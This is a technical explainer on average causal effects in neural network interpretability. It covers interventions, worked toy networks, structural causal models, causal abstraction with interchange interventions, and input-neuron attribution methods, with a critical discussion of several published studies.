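# The average causal effect of neurons and components in neural networks

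## What a causal effect inside a network is

The average causal effect of a part of a neural network is how much the network's output changes, on average over many inputs, when an experimenter sets that part to one value instead of another. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use it to find out which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour. The idea comes from statistics, where it is used to describe the average effect of a drug on a population of patients. In a network, the inputs correspond to the patients, and the treatment is overwriting one of the network's internal values.

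### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or words encoded as numbers, into another. Its smallest part is the unit, or neuron, which computes a single number. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result for a given input is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations vary from input to input.

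Many image networks use convolutional filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, so thousands of units detect the same pattern in different places. This sharing leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) puts the number in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 at about 1,000, compared with about 150 million in V1, the corresponding region of the human brain.

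Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. That list is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a model with 7 billion parameters, write the work of one layer as a sum:

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

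The new stream z_l is the sum of the old stream, the output a_l of an attention layer, and the output m_l of a small feedforward network. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which are the only components that move information between token positions. After the final layer, a set of weights converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

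A component is any part that an experimenter can change as a whole: a unit, a filter, a head, a layer.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather drives both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this example in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their statistics primer, to distinguish conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on low sales means selecting the days when sales were low. Those days were mostly cool, so crime was low too. Intervening means shutting the ice cream shops. Sales then no longer depend on the weather, and crime does not change.

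The notation do(X = x) denotes the second operation. E[Y | X = x] is the mean of Y among the cases where X equals x, whereas E[Y | do(X = x)] is the mean Y would have if we set X to x in every case. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl applies the do-operator by replacing the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. Any function that reads X then receives the constant, which can change its output and the results of later computations.

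The average causal effect (ACE) compares two such interventions. For a variable h with the values 0 and 1,

ACE = E[y | do(h = 1)] − E[y | do(h = 0)].

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) applied this definition to neural networks in *Neural Network Attributions*. They warn that E[y | x = 1] and E[y | do(x = 1)] look similar but have different meanings. Most units take a continuous range of values, so the experimenter has to specify two values to compare, or one value and a baseline.

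The two readings can disagree about whether a drug helps or harms. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through records of 700 patients, some of whom took a drug. The raw recovery rate is lower among patients who took the drug, but this comparison is misleading because men and women took it at different rates and also recovered at different rates. Calculating recovery rates separately for each sex and weighting them by that sex's share of the population gives an overall rate of 0.832 if everyone takes the drug and 0.7818 if nobody does. The ACE is therefore 0.0502, a gain of about five percentage points.

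Not all authors use "average causal effect" to mean the same thing. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) defines it as an expected value based on signed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, so its figures are not comparable with a difference of means.

### A network worked by hand

The following network has one input, three units and one output.

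- x is a fair coin: 0 or 1 with equal probability
- h1 = x
- h2 = ReLU(x − h1)
- h3 = x, with an outgoing weight of 0
- y = h1 + h2

Because h3 has an outgoing weight of 0, it drops out of the sum for y. The network has only two inputs, so every experiment fits in a small table.

| Intervention | x | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Mean of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
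| h3 forced to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| h3 forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h3 forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| h3 forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h1 forced to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| h1 forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| h1 forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the undisturbed network, h3 and y are equal on every input, so they are perfectly correlated and the observed contrast E[y | h3 = 1] − E[y | h3 = 0] is 1. But the mean output is 0.5 whether the experimenter forces h3 to 1 or to 0, so the ACE is zero. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* describes the same pattern in smokers, whose stained fingers predict lung cancer even though scrubbing off the stains doesn't lower the risk.

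The unit h1 does affect the output, but its ACE is only half its observed contrast. The observed contrast is also 1, since y is 1 whenever h1 is 1 and 0 whenever h1 is 0. The mean output is 1 when h1 is forced to 1, but 0.5 rather than 0 when h1 is forced to 0, because in the run with x = 1, h2 computes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and brings the output back to 1. The ACE of h1 is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The observed contrast does not include h2's response because, without intervention, h1 is 0 only when x is 0, and h2 is then 0 too.

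The example reflects behavior measured in a real language model. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the loss. They built a toy model to explain this, and it gives the same outputs as the one here on a coin-valued input.

What about h2 itself? It is 0 on both natural inputs, so recordings offer no contrast at all. Forcing it to 1 raises the mean output to 1.5, forcing it to 0 leaves the mean at 0.5, and its ACE is therefore 1, the largest of the three. A unit that is never active in normal use can have a large average causal effect. The ACE measures how the output responds to a forced value, which is a different matter from how much the unit contributes when nobody interferes. (With x = 1 and h2 forced to 1 the output is 2, a value the network never produces on its own.)

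### One input and many

An average causal effect (ACE) is the mean of individual effects, one per input. The individual effect of h1 for an input x is the output with h1 forced to 1 minus the output with h1 forced to 0. This is 1 − 0 = 1 for x = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x = 1. The ACE is the mean of these two effects, 0.5, which is not the effect for either input.

The ACE also depends on the coin's bias. If x is 1 with probability p, the ACE of h1 is 1 − p. With p = 0.9 it falls to 0.1, although the network is unchanged, while the observed contrast stays at 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1. An ACE therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs, and a figure without the distribution is incomplete. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) accordingly defines what a study reports as the mean of a score over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution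 of interventions.

Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out. A unit that raises the output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an ACE of zero, the same as h3, which does nothing. McGrath and colleagues therefore define each effect for a single context (one prompt) and plot the effects for individual prompts alongside their average.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) gives a further reason to look at single inputs. Intervening on each neuron in turn shows a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, which only reproduces the wiring diagram. The paper instead uses counterfactuals, which describe what a later value in one observed run would have been if an earlier value had been different. The objection about wiring applies to testing whether a causal link exists. It applies less to the ACE, which measures the size of an effect and can differ by a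 factor of a thousand between two units with identical connections.

### Why networks suit causal experiments

In medicine, nobody can observe a drug's effect on an individual patient, because the patient either takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome never happens. Trials get round this by randomly assigning many patients to two groups and comparing the group averages. In a network, the experimenter can run the same input twice, once with each forced value, and subtract one output from the other. Asiaee notes that no randomness remains inside the network once the input and the intervention are fixed. Some networks, such as the diffusion models that generate images, draw random numbers as they run. This noise counts as a further input, which the experimenter can also hold constant.

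Experiment is also hard to do without here, and the toy network shows why. When a trial is impossible, statisticians can sometimes recover a causal effect from records by comparing like with like. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell do this with their drug data. They take the recovery rate within each sex and then average over the sexes. Their general rule is to hold constant the direct causes of the variable in question. The only direct cause of h1 is x, so the rule gives

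E[y | do(h1 = 0)] = E[y | h1 = 0, x = 0] · P(x = 0) + E[y | h1 = 0, x = 1] · P(x = 1).

The last conditional mean is the average output over inputs where x is 1 and h1 is 0. No such inputs exist, because h1 copies x. The drug records contained treated and untreated patients of both sexes, but a deterministic unit has only one value for each setting of its direct causes. The rule therefore can't be applied, however many recordings we collect. Running the network once with x set to 1 and h1 forced to 0 gives the missing number.

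Such runs are easy to do. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists what researchers can do with artificial networks that neuroscientists cannot do with brains: record every neuron on millions of stimuli without noise, return later to the same unchanged neurons, read every connection and its strength, and switch off any neuron or set it to a chosen activation. Researchers at different institutions can also study the same network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

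An intervention on a network is less prone to side effects than most medical interventions. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out that the do-operator tacitly assumes an intervention has no side effects, and that forcing a drug on someone with religious objections may affect their recovery in ways the drug alone would not. Overwriting an activation in a network can affect the output only through the functions that read that activation.

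McGrath and colleagues call the situation "almost the opposite" of most real-world causal analysis, since the investigator knows the causal model with certainty, including every parameter. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that these systems should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed and deterministic, and people designed and built them. That is reasonable as far as access goes, but McGrath and colleagues also point out that the variables in a network, apart from inputs and outputs, have no obvious meaning, whereas an epidemiological study starts with meaningful variables (smoking, age, lung cancer) and unknown causal links. An experimenter can measure the ACE of any unit in a network without knowing what the unit represents, or whether a single unit is the right thing to measure. McGrath and colleagues chose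 to measure whole layers, and conceded that this was probably too coarse.

### The output and the world

All these are effects on what a network computes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure how an input influences the output of a learned function, whatever the function has learned. They distinguish this from research that tries to discover whether one feature of the data causes another. McGrath and colleagues likewise say they are not suggesting that networks naturally form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes.

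To see the gap, suppose the toy network forecasts crime. Its input x is 1 on days when ice cream sales were high, and its output y is 1 when it forecasts high crime. The forecasts will be good as long as hot weather drives both ice cream sales and crime. Forcing x from 0 to 1 changes y from 0 to 1, so the ACE of the input on the forecast is 1. That is correct for the network, but closing every ice cream shop in the city would not change the amount of crime.

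## Writing a network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables and a rule for computing each of them from its direct causes. Asiaee writes it as M = (U, V, F). U contains the outside variables, whose values the model takes as given. V contains the variables that the model computes, and F contains one function for each variable in V. The only randomness comes from a probability distribution over U. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it helps to compute.

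The functions work in only one direction. If the rule for h1 is h1 := x, then forcing x to 1 makes h1 equal to 1, but forcing h1 to 1 does not change x. Causal models use the assignment sign := because an ordinary equation has no direction.

The toy network with the coin-valued input is already an SCM. The coin x is its outside variable, and h1, h2, h3 and y each have a function. Its graph has arrows from x to h1, h2 and h3, from h1 to h2 and y, and from h2 to y. The network's connection from h3 to y has a weight of 0, so the graph has no arrow there. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats A as a parent of B only if changing A while holding everything else fixed can change B. The graph therefore follows from the functions and can have fewer arrows than the wiring diagram.

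### The exact model

In a feedforward network all connections run from earlier layers to later ones, and nobody has to discover its causal model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state this as a proposition. Give every unit its own variable, take the network's own computation as that variable's function, and the result is an SCM in which only the input is random. Asiaee's running example has two hidden layers:

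H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

Here the input X is the outside variable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead use an outside variable U that produces the input. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and U gives them a common cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the pixels don't cause one another, because someone can paint one part of a picture an odd colour without changing the pixels next to it. Either version works for an intervention on a hidden unit, because forcing H1 to a value doesn't affect anything before it.

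Forcing a unit to a constant is a hard intervention. A soft intervention puts in a different function that still reads the unit's inputs, as when an experimenter replaces a group of units with a simple linear formula. In both cases, evaluating the altered model and running the altered network are the same calculation, so the exact model's predictions have no error. (Substituting the functions into one another even removes the hidden units, leaving a model of inputs and outputs only.)

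### Choosing the variables

The experimenter still has to decide what counts as one variable. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran et al., 2018) describes this choice for image classifiers. If the variables are filters, each filter has an arrow from every filter in the previous layer. If the variables are whole layers, the graph is a chain with one arrow from each layer to the next.

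A coarse variable is still exact as long as its value includes the output of every unit inside it. The value of a layer is then a list with one number per unit, and the value of a filter is a grid with one number per position in the image. But an experimenter who overwrites a whole layer learns only how much the layer matters, not which of its units were responsible.

Transformers need more arrows than a chain, because of their skip connections. These are the paths by which the residual stream carries earlier results past a layer unchanged. Since each layer adds its attention output a_l and its feedforward output m_l to the stream, after L layers the stream is

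z_L = z_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where z_0 encodes the input tokens. An attention layer that reads the stream therefore reads z_0 and the output of every earlier layer, and all of these are its direct causes. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, shows the difference in scale. One variable for z_0, one for each of its 12 attention layers and 12 feedforward layers, and one for the output make 26 variables. Every earlier variable has an arrow to every later one, which gives 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 arrows. A chain of the same length would have 25.

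The toy network has a skip connection, since h2 reads x directly as well as through h1. This lets h2 compensate for a change in h1. In a chain, a later layer would receive only the altered value and have no other input to compare it with.

We could also keep the stream states z_l as variables. The graph would then have far fewer arrows and be just as exact, but it would allow different interventions. Forcing a_l changes one term of a sum, while forcing z_l at every token position overrides all earlier layers.

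### Networks with loops

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden state back into itself. If we write this literally as h := f(x, h), the state is its own cause and the graph contains a loop.

A model with a loop may have no solution, or several. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two variables, in which X := 6 if Y is true and X := 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is at most 5, no pair of values satisfies both rules, because X = 0 makes Y true, which makes X equal to 6, which makes Y false, which makes X equal to 0 again. If Y is instead true exactly when X is greater than 5, two pairs satisfy the rules (6 with true, 0 with false). Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid loops because a cyclic SCM may not determine a unique probability distribution over its variables.

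The solution is to unroll the network in time, with a separate copy of the state for every step:

h_1 = f(x_1, h_0), h_2 = f(x_2, h_1), h_3 = f(x_3, h_2), …

All arrows now point forward in time. But each unit has become a separate variable at each step, so do(h = v) is incomplete until the experimenter specifies which steps it applies to. In sequence prediction, when the output at one step becomes the input at the next, earlier inputs cause later ones, so it is no longer safe to treat the inputs as causally unrelated.

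### Models fitted to a network

The exact model of a large network is correct but explains very little. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) uses the example of a pedestrian detector. Naming a particular neuron as the cause of a detection may be technically correct, but a person will want to ask about the head in the picture, and no single neuron corresponds to the head. In 2018, two research groups tried to avoid this problem by fitting smaller causal models to data from a network. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, though its shortcomings are still instructive.

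Narendra and colleagues studied three image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They reduced each filter's response to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the filter's output grid. They then used linear regression and similar methods to predict each filter's norm from the norms of all the filters in the layer before, and these regressions served as the functions of the SCM. A table of conditional probabilities would have been far too large. Some filters in the classifier VGG19 have 256 parents, and even if each parent were only on or off, the table for one such filter would need 2^256 rows, or about 10^77.

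Because recordings alone would not reveal causal effects, Narendra and colleagues set a random 10% of the filters in a layer to zero, recorded how the later layers responded, and added these runs to the data before fitting the equations. To check the fitted equations, they used them alone to classify the images.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.91 | 0.902 |
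| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 |

They called these accuracies "reasonable and satisfactory", but accuracy measures agreement with the correct labels, and a causal model of a network should reproduce the network's outputs, including its mistakes. The fitted model of LeNet5 is 12.4 percentage points more accurate than LeNet5, so on at least 12.4% of the images it is right and LeNet5 is wrong. Those images make up at least 42% of LeNet5's errors, so the fitted model is not a faithful copy. Someone using it to find out why LeNet5 misclassified an image would, in many cases, be studying a model that classified the image correctly.

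The close match in accuracy for VGG19 is only limited evidence that the fitted model makes the same predictions as the network. The network is wrong on 9% of the images and the fitted model on 9.8%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0.8% of the images, if their errors coincide, to 18.8%, if they are wrong on different images. We can't tell which from the accuracies alone. For ResNet32, the fitted model was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the network. ResNet32 relies on skip connections, but Narendra and colleagues gave each filter only the preceding layer's filters as parents. The missing arrows for skip connections may explain part of the drop, though they did not test this.

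Narendra and colleagues also tried a cruder version that recorded one bit per filter. For VGG19, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) predicted the individual bits with an average accuracy of 0.987, but the assembled model classified images worse than random guessing would. The researchers attributed this to the information lost in reducing a grid to a bit. Fitting each equation well evidently doesn't guarantee that the whole chain will behave like the network.

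Narendra and colleagues used the fitted model to rank filters by importance without retraining the network after every removal. They set one filter's norm to zero in the equations and measured how far the fitted model's accuracy fell. In the first convolutional layer of VGG19, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked as the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 as the least. The researchers did not check this ranking by zeroing the same filters in VGG19 itself, although they had already zeroed filters at random to produce their data. Another reason to doubt the ranking is that the fitted model treats two responses with the same norm as identical, even if one is strong in the top left of the image and the other in the bottom right.

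### Concepts as variables

Harradon and colleagues wanted variables that a person could recognise. They obtained them with autoencoders, small networks that compress their input into a code and then reconstruct the input from the code. They inserted three or four of these at different depths of an image classifier, and each code consisted of a set of small images, which they treated as concepts. Training used two reconstruction losses:

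L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|

L_deep = KL( r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))) )

Here a is a layer's activations, c the encoder, d the decoder, and r the rest of the network. The shallow loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and the reconstructed activations. The deep loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output probabilities with the original activations and with the reconstructed ones. Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss much more weight. This let the decoder change the activations somewhat as long as the classification stayed the same, which made it easier to learn readable concepts. Another loss favoured sparse, smooth concept images.

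Activations in a layer are correlated in complicated ways, so overwriting them directly can create combinations that no image would produce. Harradon and colleagues also used the autoencoders to intervene, because they expected the decoder to preserve these correlations. They zeroed each concept image with probability 0.1, averaged every concept image into one number, and sorted the numbers into two bins. They then fitted a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

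They ranked the concepts by what they called the expected causal effect. It starts from the effect of one forced value,

Effect(x_i → x_j, Z) = P(x_j | do(x_i), Z′) − P(x_j | Z′),

where Z is the evidence about a case and Z′ is the part of that evidence that does not lie downstream of X_i. The expected causal effect is the mean of these effects over the values of X_i, weighted by P(x_i | Z).

The expected causal effect differs from the ACE because it compares forcing a value with leaving the network alone, and its weighted mean can be zero even when the unit affects the output. Suppose a network has only one unit, h, which copies a fair coin, and the output y copies h. The ACE of h is 1. Without evidence, forcing h to 1 raises the probability of y = 1 from 0.5 to 1 and forcing h to 0 lowers it from 0.5 to 0, so the expected causal effect is zero. If the evidence includes y = 1, all the weight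 falls on h = 1 and the expected causal effect is 0.5.

In a VGG16 network trained to detect pedestrians, the largest expected causal effect of any concept was 0.175. A concept that seemed to pick out a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to pick out feet had an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues concluded that visible feet may matter little to the classifier. They gave no figure for how well the Bayesian network reproduced VGG16, so these are effects in a fitted model whose accuracy is unknown.

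They wrote that an ideal concept model would have the same joint distribution of inputs and outputs as the network and would respond the same way to a change in the input. Neither condition covers a change to a concept inside the network.

### Testing a simpler model by swapping activations

In causal abstraction, researchers write their hypothesis about the algorithm a network carries out as a small SCM. They then test whether interventions on the SCM's variables have the same results as corresponding interventions inside the network.

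Geiger and colleagues call the hypothesis the high-level model H and the exact model of the network the low-level model L. An alignment connects them. It assigns each variable of H its own group of units, along with a map from the activations of that group to a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. Solve gives the values that the variables take, τ translates the network's values into those of H, and ω translates the intervention. We can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the small model, and we should end up with the same values.

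The usual test is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations of a group of units, then runs it on the base with those units set to the recorded values. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patching" as another name for this operation. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

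A network that Geiger and colleagues use as an example is small enough to test by hand. It computes the larger of two positive numbers:

- y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- z = (y1 + y2 + y3) / 2

Here are two hypotheses about how the network works. In the choice model, a variable c records whether x1 is at least as large as x2, and the output is x1 if so and x2 if not. In the gap model, a variable g is the distance between x1 and x2, and the output is (x1 + x2 + g) / 2. Both models give the right answer for every pair of positive numbers, and both align their middle variable with the units y1 and y2 and leave out y3. The table shows what happens when the base is (2, 1) and the experimenter takes y1 and y2 from various sources.

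| Source | Output of the network | Output of the choice model | Output of the gap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the only possible numbers are 1 and 2, there are four inputs and sixteen pairs of base and source. The gap model agrees with the network on all sixteen, an accuracy of 1. The choice model agrees on six, an accuracy of 0.375, and in four of those six the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues derive the choice model by simplifying this network step by step, and describe it as an abstraction of the network. That description holds for the model's answers when nothing is swapped, but it fails under swaps because the variable c records only which number is larger, while the network's last step also uses how much larger it is.

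An interchange intervention uses only values that the units take on some real input, so it is narrower than the interventions behind an ACE. In the coin network, h2 is 0 on both inputs, so swapping its activation never changes the output, although its ACE is 1. An interchange intervention can still combine values in a new way. With base (2, 2) and source (1, 2), the network for the larger number outputs 2.5, more than any number in either input.

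Like an ACE, the accuracy score depends on the chosen distribution, here the distribution of swaps. Asiaee trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and removed half of the units in its second hidden layer, the 256 whose activations varied least. He then tested the pruned network as a high-level model of the original. In each trial, every remaining unit had a probability p of having its activation swapped for its activation on a different image, with the same swaps made in both networks. The two networks gave the same prediction in 99.0% of trials with p = 0.1, but in only 68.9% with p = 0.5. Three other ways of simplifying the layer to the same size did worse at p = 0.5. Asiaee adds that even a precise estimate of the score doesn't establish whether the abstraction captures the causal structure the researcher cares about.

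### Variables spread over many units

So far each high-level variable has had its own group of units. *Causal Abstraction* includes a network built by hand to have this property. It receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis is that it first determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources, one for each pair. The network agrees with the hypothesis on every swap. For a network trained on the same task, Geiger and colleagues report that the weights provide no insight into whether it uses this algorithm.

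The difficulty, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, is that swapping individual neurons presupposes that the variable sits in particular neurons, and networks often spread it over overlapping directions. Suppose two units store the numbers x1 and x2 in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2

y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

We want to replace x1 in the base (1, 1) with its value in the source (0, 1), which should give (0, 1). Swapping y1 alone leaves the units storing roughly (0.12, 0.68), which matches neither input. The units together hold both x1 and x2, but y1 is a mix of the two, so swapping it changes both. If we first rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, swap x1, and then rotate again, the units store exactly (0, 1).

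This is a distributed interchange intervention. For the activations h of a whole layer, and with the notation of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) slightly simplified, it is

h_new = R⁻¹( P_0·R·h_base + P_1·R·h_source ),

where R is a rotation, P_1 keeps the k rotated coordinates that carry the variable, and P_0 keeps all the others.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the procedure. The researcher freezes the network's weights, chooses k (by manual search in the standard version), and draws many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the high-level model supplies the output expected after the swap. Training then adjusts R to bring the network's output after the swap as close to that target as possible. For the network trained on pairs of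 shapes, Geiger and colleagues report learning a rotation under which the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the method to language models and combines it with an approach closer to the fitted models of 2018. A surrogate analysis first suggested that the models might be using two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units of measurement. The search then tested whether the models represented these variables and whether swapping them changed the answers. The paper concludes that both differences influence the models' decisions. The evidence for this comes from interventions on the language models themselves rather than from the surrogate, a step missing from the VGG19 filter ranking.

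A learned alignment calls for some caution because it is trained to fit the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that users of the method take a low training loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A low loss means that some alignment makes the algorithm fit, but other algorithms may fit the same network equally well.

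## The average causal effect of an input neuron

An input neuron holds one number from the data, such as the brightness of a pixel or the width of a petal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues brought the ACE into neural network research to measure how much one input neuron affects one output neuron.

Substituting the hidden units out of the network's exact SCM leaves each output as a single function of the inputs,

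y = f(x_1, x_2, …, x_k).

E[y | do(x_i = α)] is then the average of f over the data, with x_i fixed at α and the other inputs left unchanged.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each forced value with a baseline:

ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline_i.

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(x_i = v)] over all values v between the lowest and highest x_i can take, with every value equally likely. A positive ACE means that forcing x_i to α gives a higher mean output than forcing it to a random value in its range. The uniform distribution was chosen because it assumes nothing about which value an experimenter will pick. Another distribution, or a single reference value, can be used when there is a reason to prefer one.

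The baseline changes the scale of the ACE. If x_i is either 0 or 1, the baseline lies halfway between the two mean outputs, so the ACE of x_i = 1 is half the difference E[y | do(x_i = 1)] − E[y | do(x_i = 0)].

### A product of two inputs

If y = ab, with a uniform on [0, 10] and b independently uniform on [0, 100], then forcing a to 3 gives a mean output of 3 × 50 = 150. Forcing a to a random value in its range gives a mean of 5 × 50 = 250. The ACE of a = 3 is therefore 150 − 250 = −100, regardless of the value of b on any particular input.

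The ACE depends on the range of a as well as on the function. If a ranged only from 0 to 4, the baseline would be 2 × 50 = 100 and the ACE of a = 3 would be +50.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same function to criticise Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method. It moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

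IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

With the reference input (2, 2), a receives a score of 3.5 on the input (3, 5) and 51 on the input (3, 100). Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, because a has the same value and the same reference value in both cases.

But in the product of *a* and *b*, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. Raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when *b* is 5 and 100 when *b* is 100. Integrated Gradients takes the change in output from the reference input to one particular input and divides it among the input neurons, and *a*'s share should be larger when *b* is larger.

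The ACE averages over this dependence. On a single input, forcing a to 3 instead of a random value changes the mean output by 3b − 5b = −2b, which is −10 when b is 5 and −200 when b is 100. Averaged over b, the change is −100. This average summarizes a's role across the whole distribution well, but it doesn't explain well why the network gave 300 for the input (3, 100).

The ACEs also don't add up to the output's distance from its mean. For the input (3, 100), they are −100 for a and +250 for b, a total of 150, but the output is only 50 above its mean of 250. The difference of −100 comes from the interaction between a and b. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they don't intend the ACE to divide an output among its inputs.

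### Estimating the mean output

The direct way to estimate E[y | do(x_i = α)] is to take many inputs from the data, set x_i to α in each, run the network and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoided this because it requires a pass through the training data for every forced value, and because they expected the estimate to vary a lot when there are many inputs. The second reason is weak, because the standard error of a mean depends on the spread of the output and the number of samples, not the number of inputs. With 10,000 random samples of an output between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.005.

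Their alternative approximates f near the average input μ with a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the function's value, slope and curvature at one point. When we average over the data, the slope terms cancel because deviations from the mean average to zero. This leaves

E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · Cov).

Here ∇²f(μ) is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of f at μ, and Cov is the table of covariances between inputs. The trace, Tr, of their product is the sum of each second derivative times the matching covariance. The intervention sets the i-th entry of μ to α. It also sets the i-th row and column of Cov to zero, because a forced value doesn't vary. All other means and covariances are taken directly from the data.

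The function y = ab² shows why the curvature term is needed. Suppose b is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0, so f(μ) is 0, but b² is always 1, so the true mean output is a. The second derivative with respect to b is 2a and the variance of b is 1, so the curvature term is ½ × 2a × 1 = a, and adding it to f(μ) gives the true mean.

Computing a full Hessian is slow for images, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues split the covariance matrix into its principal directions, shift the average input slightly both ways along each one, and estimate the curvature from the resulting outputs. For a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, this took 0.04 seconds per computation, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact calculation. The two curvature terms agreed almost perfectly, but this comparison doesn't show how close the whole approximation is to a direct average.

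They then repeat the estimate for evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to the results, using Bayesian model selection to choose its degree. They call the fitted curve a causal regressor. It gives the mean output for any forced value without running the network again, and its average over the range gives the baseline. Unlike an ordinary regression of y on x_i, it does not mix in the effects of correlated inputs, because it is fitted to the results of interventions.

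The calculation takes more steps for recurrent networks whose outputs feed back in as later inputs. For each forced value, the researchers take every training sequence up to the chosen step, set the value, and let the network generate what comes next. They calculate the means and covariances from these altered sequences and put them into the same formula. To limit the computation, they estimate how many steps back an input can be and still have a strong effect.

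### Four experiments

The first experiment used the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements of each flower from three species. The regressors of a small ReLU network showed that narrow, short petals favour setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica. A decision tree trained on the same data split the species by petal width in the same places. The partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, also shows a model's mean output against one input, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues overstate their case when they write that no other attribution method can give such a global picture of a network.

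For the second, they generated sequences of 10 to 15 numbers in which the first three are near 1 in one class and near −1 in the other, and the rest carry no information about the class. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, learned to classify them with 98.94% accuracy using a single hidden neuron. The ACE of the third number was zero, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive score. They then replaced each of the three numbers with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none, so the ACE was apparently right about the third.

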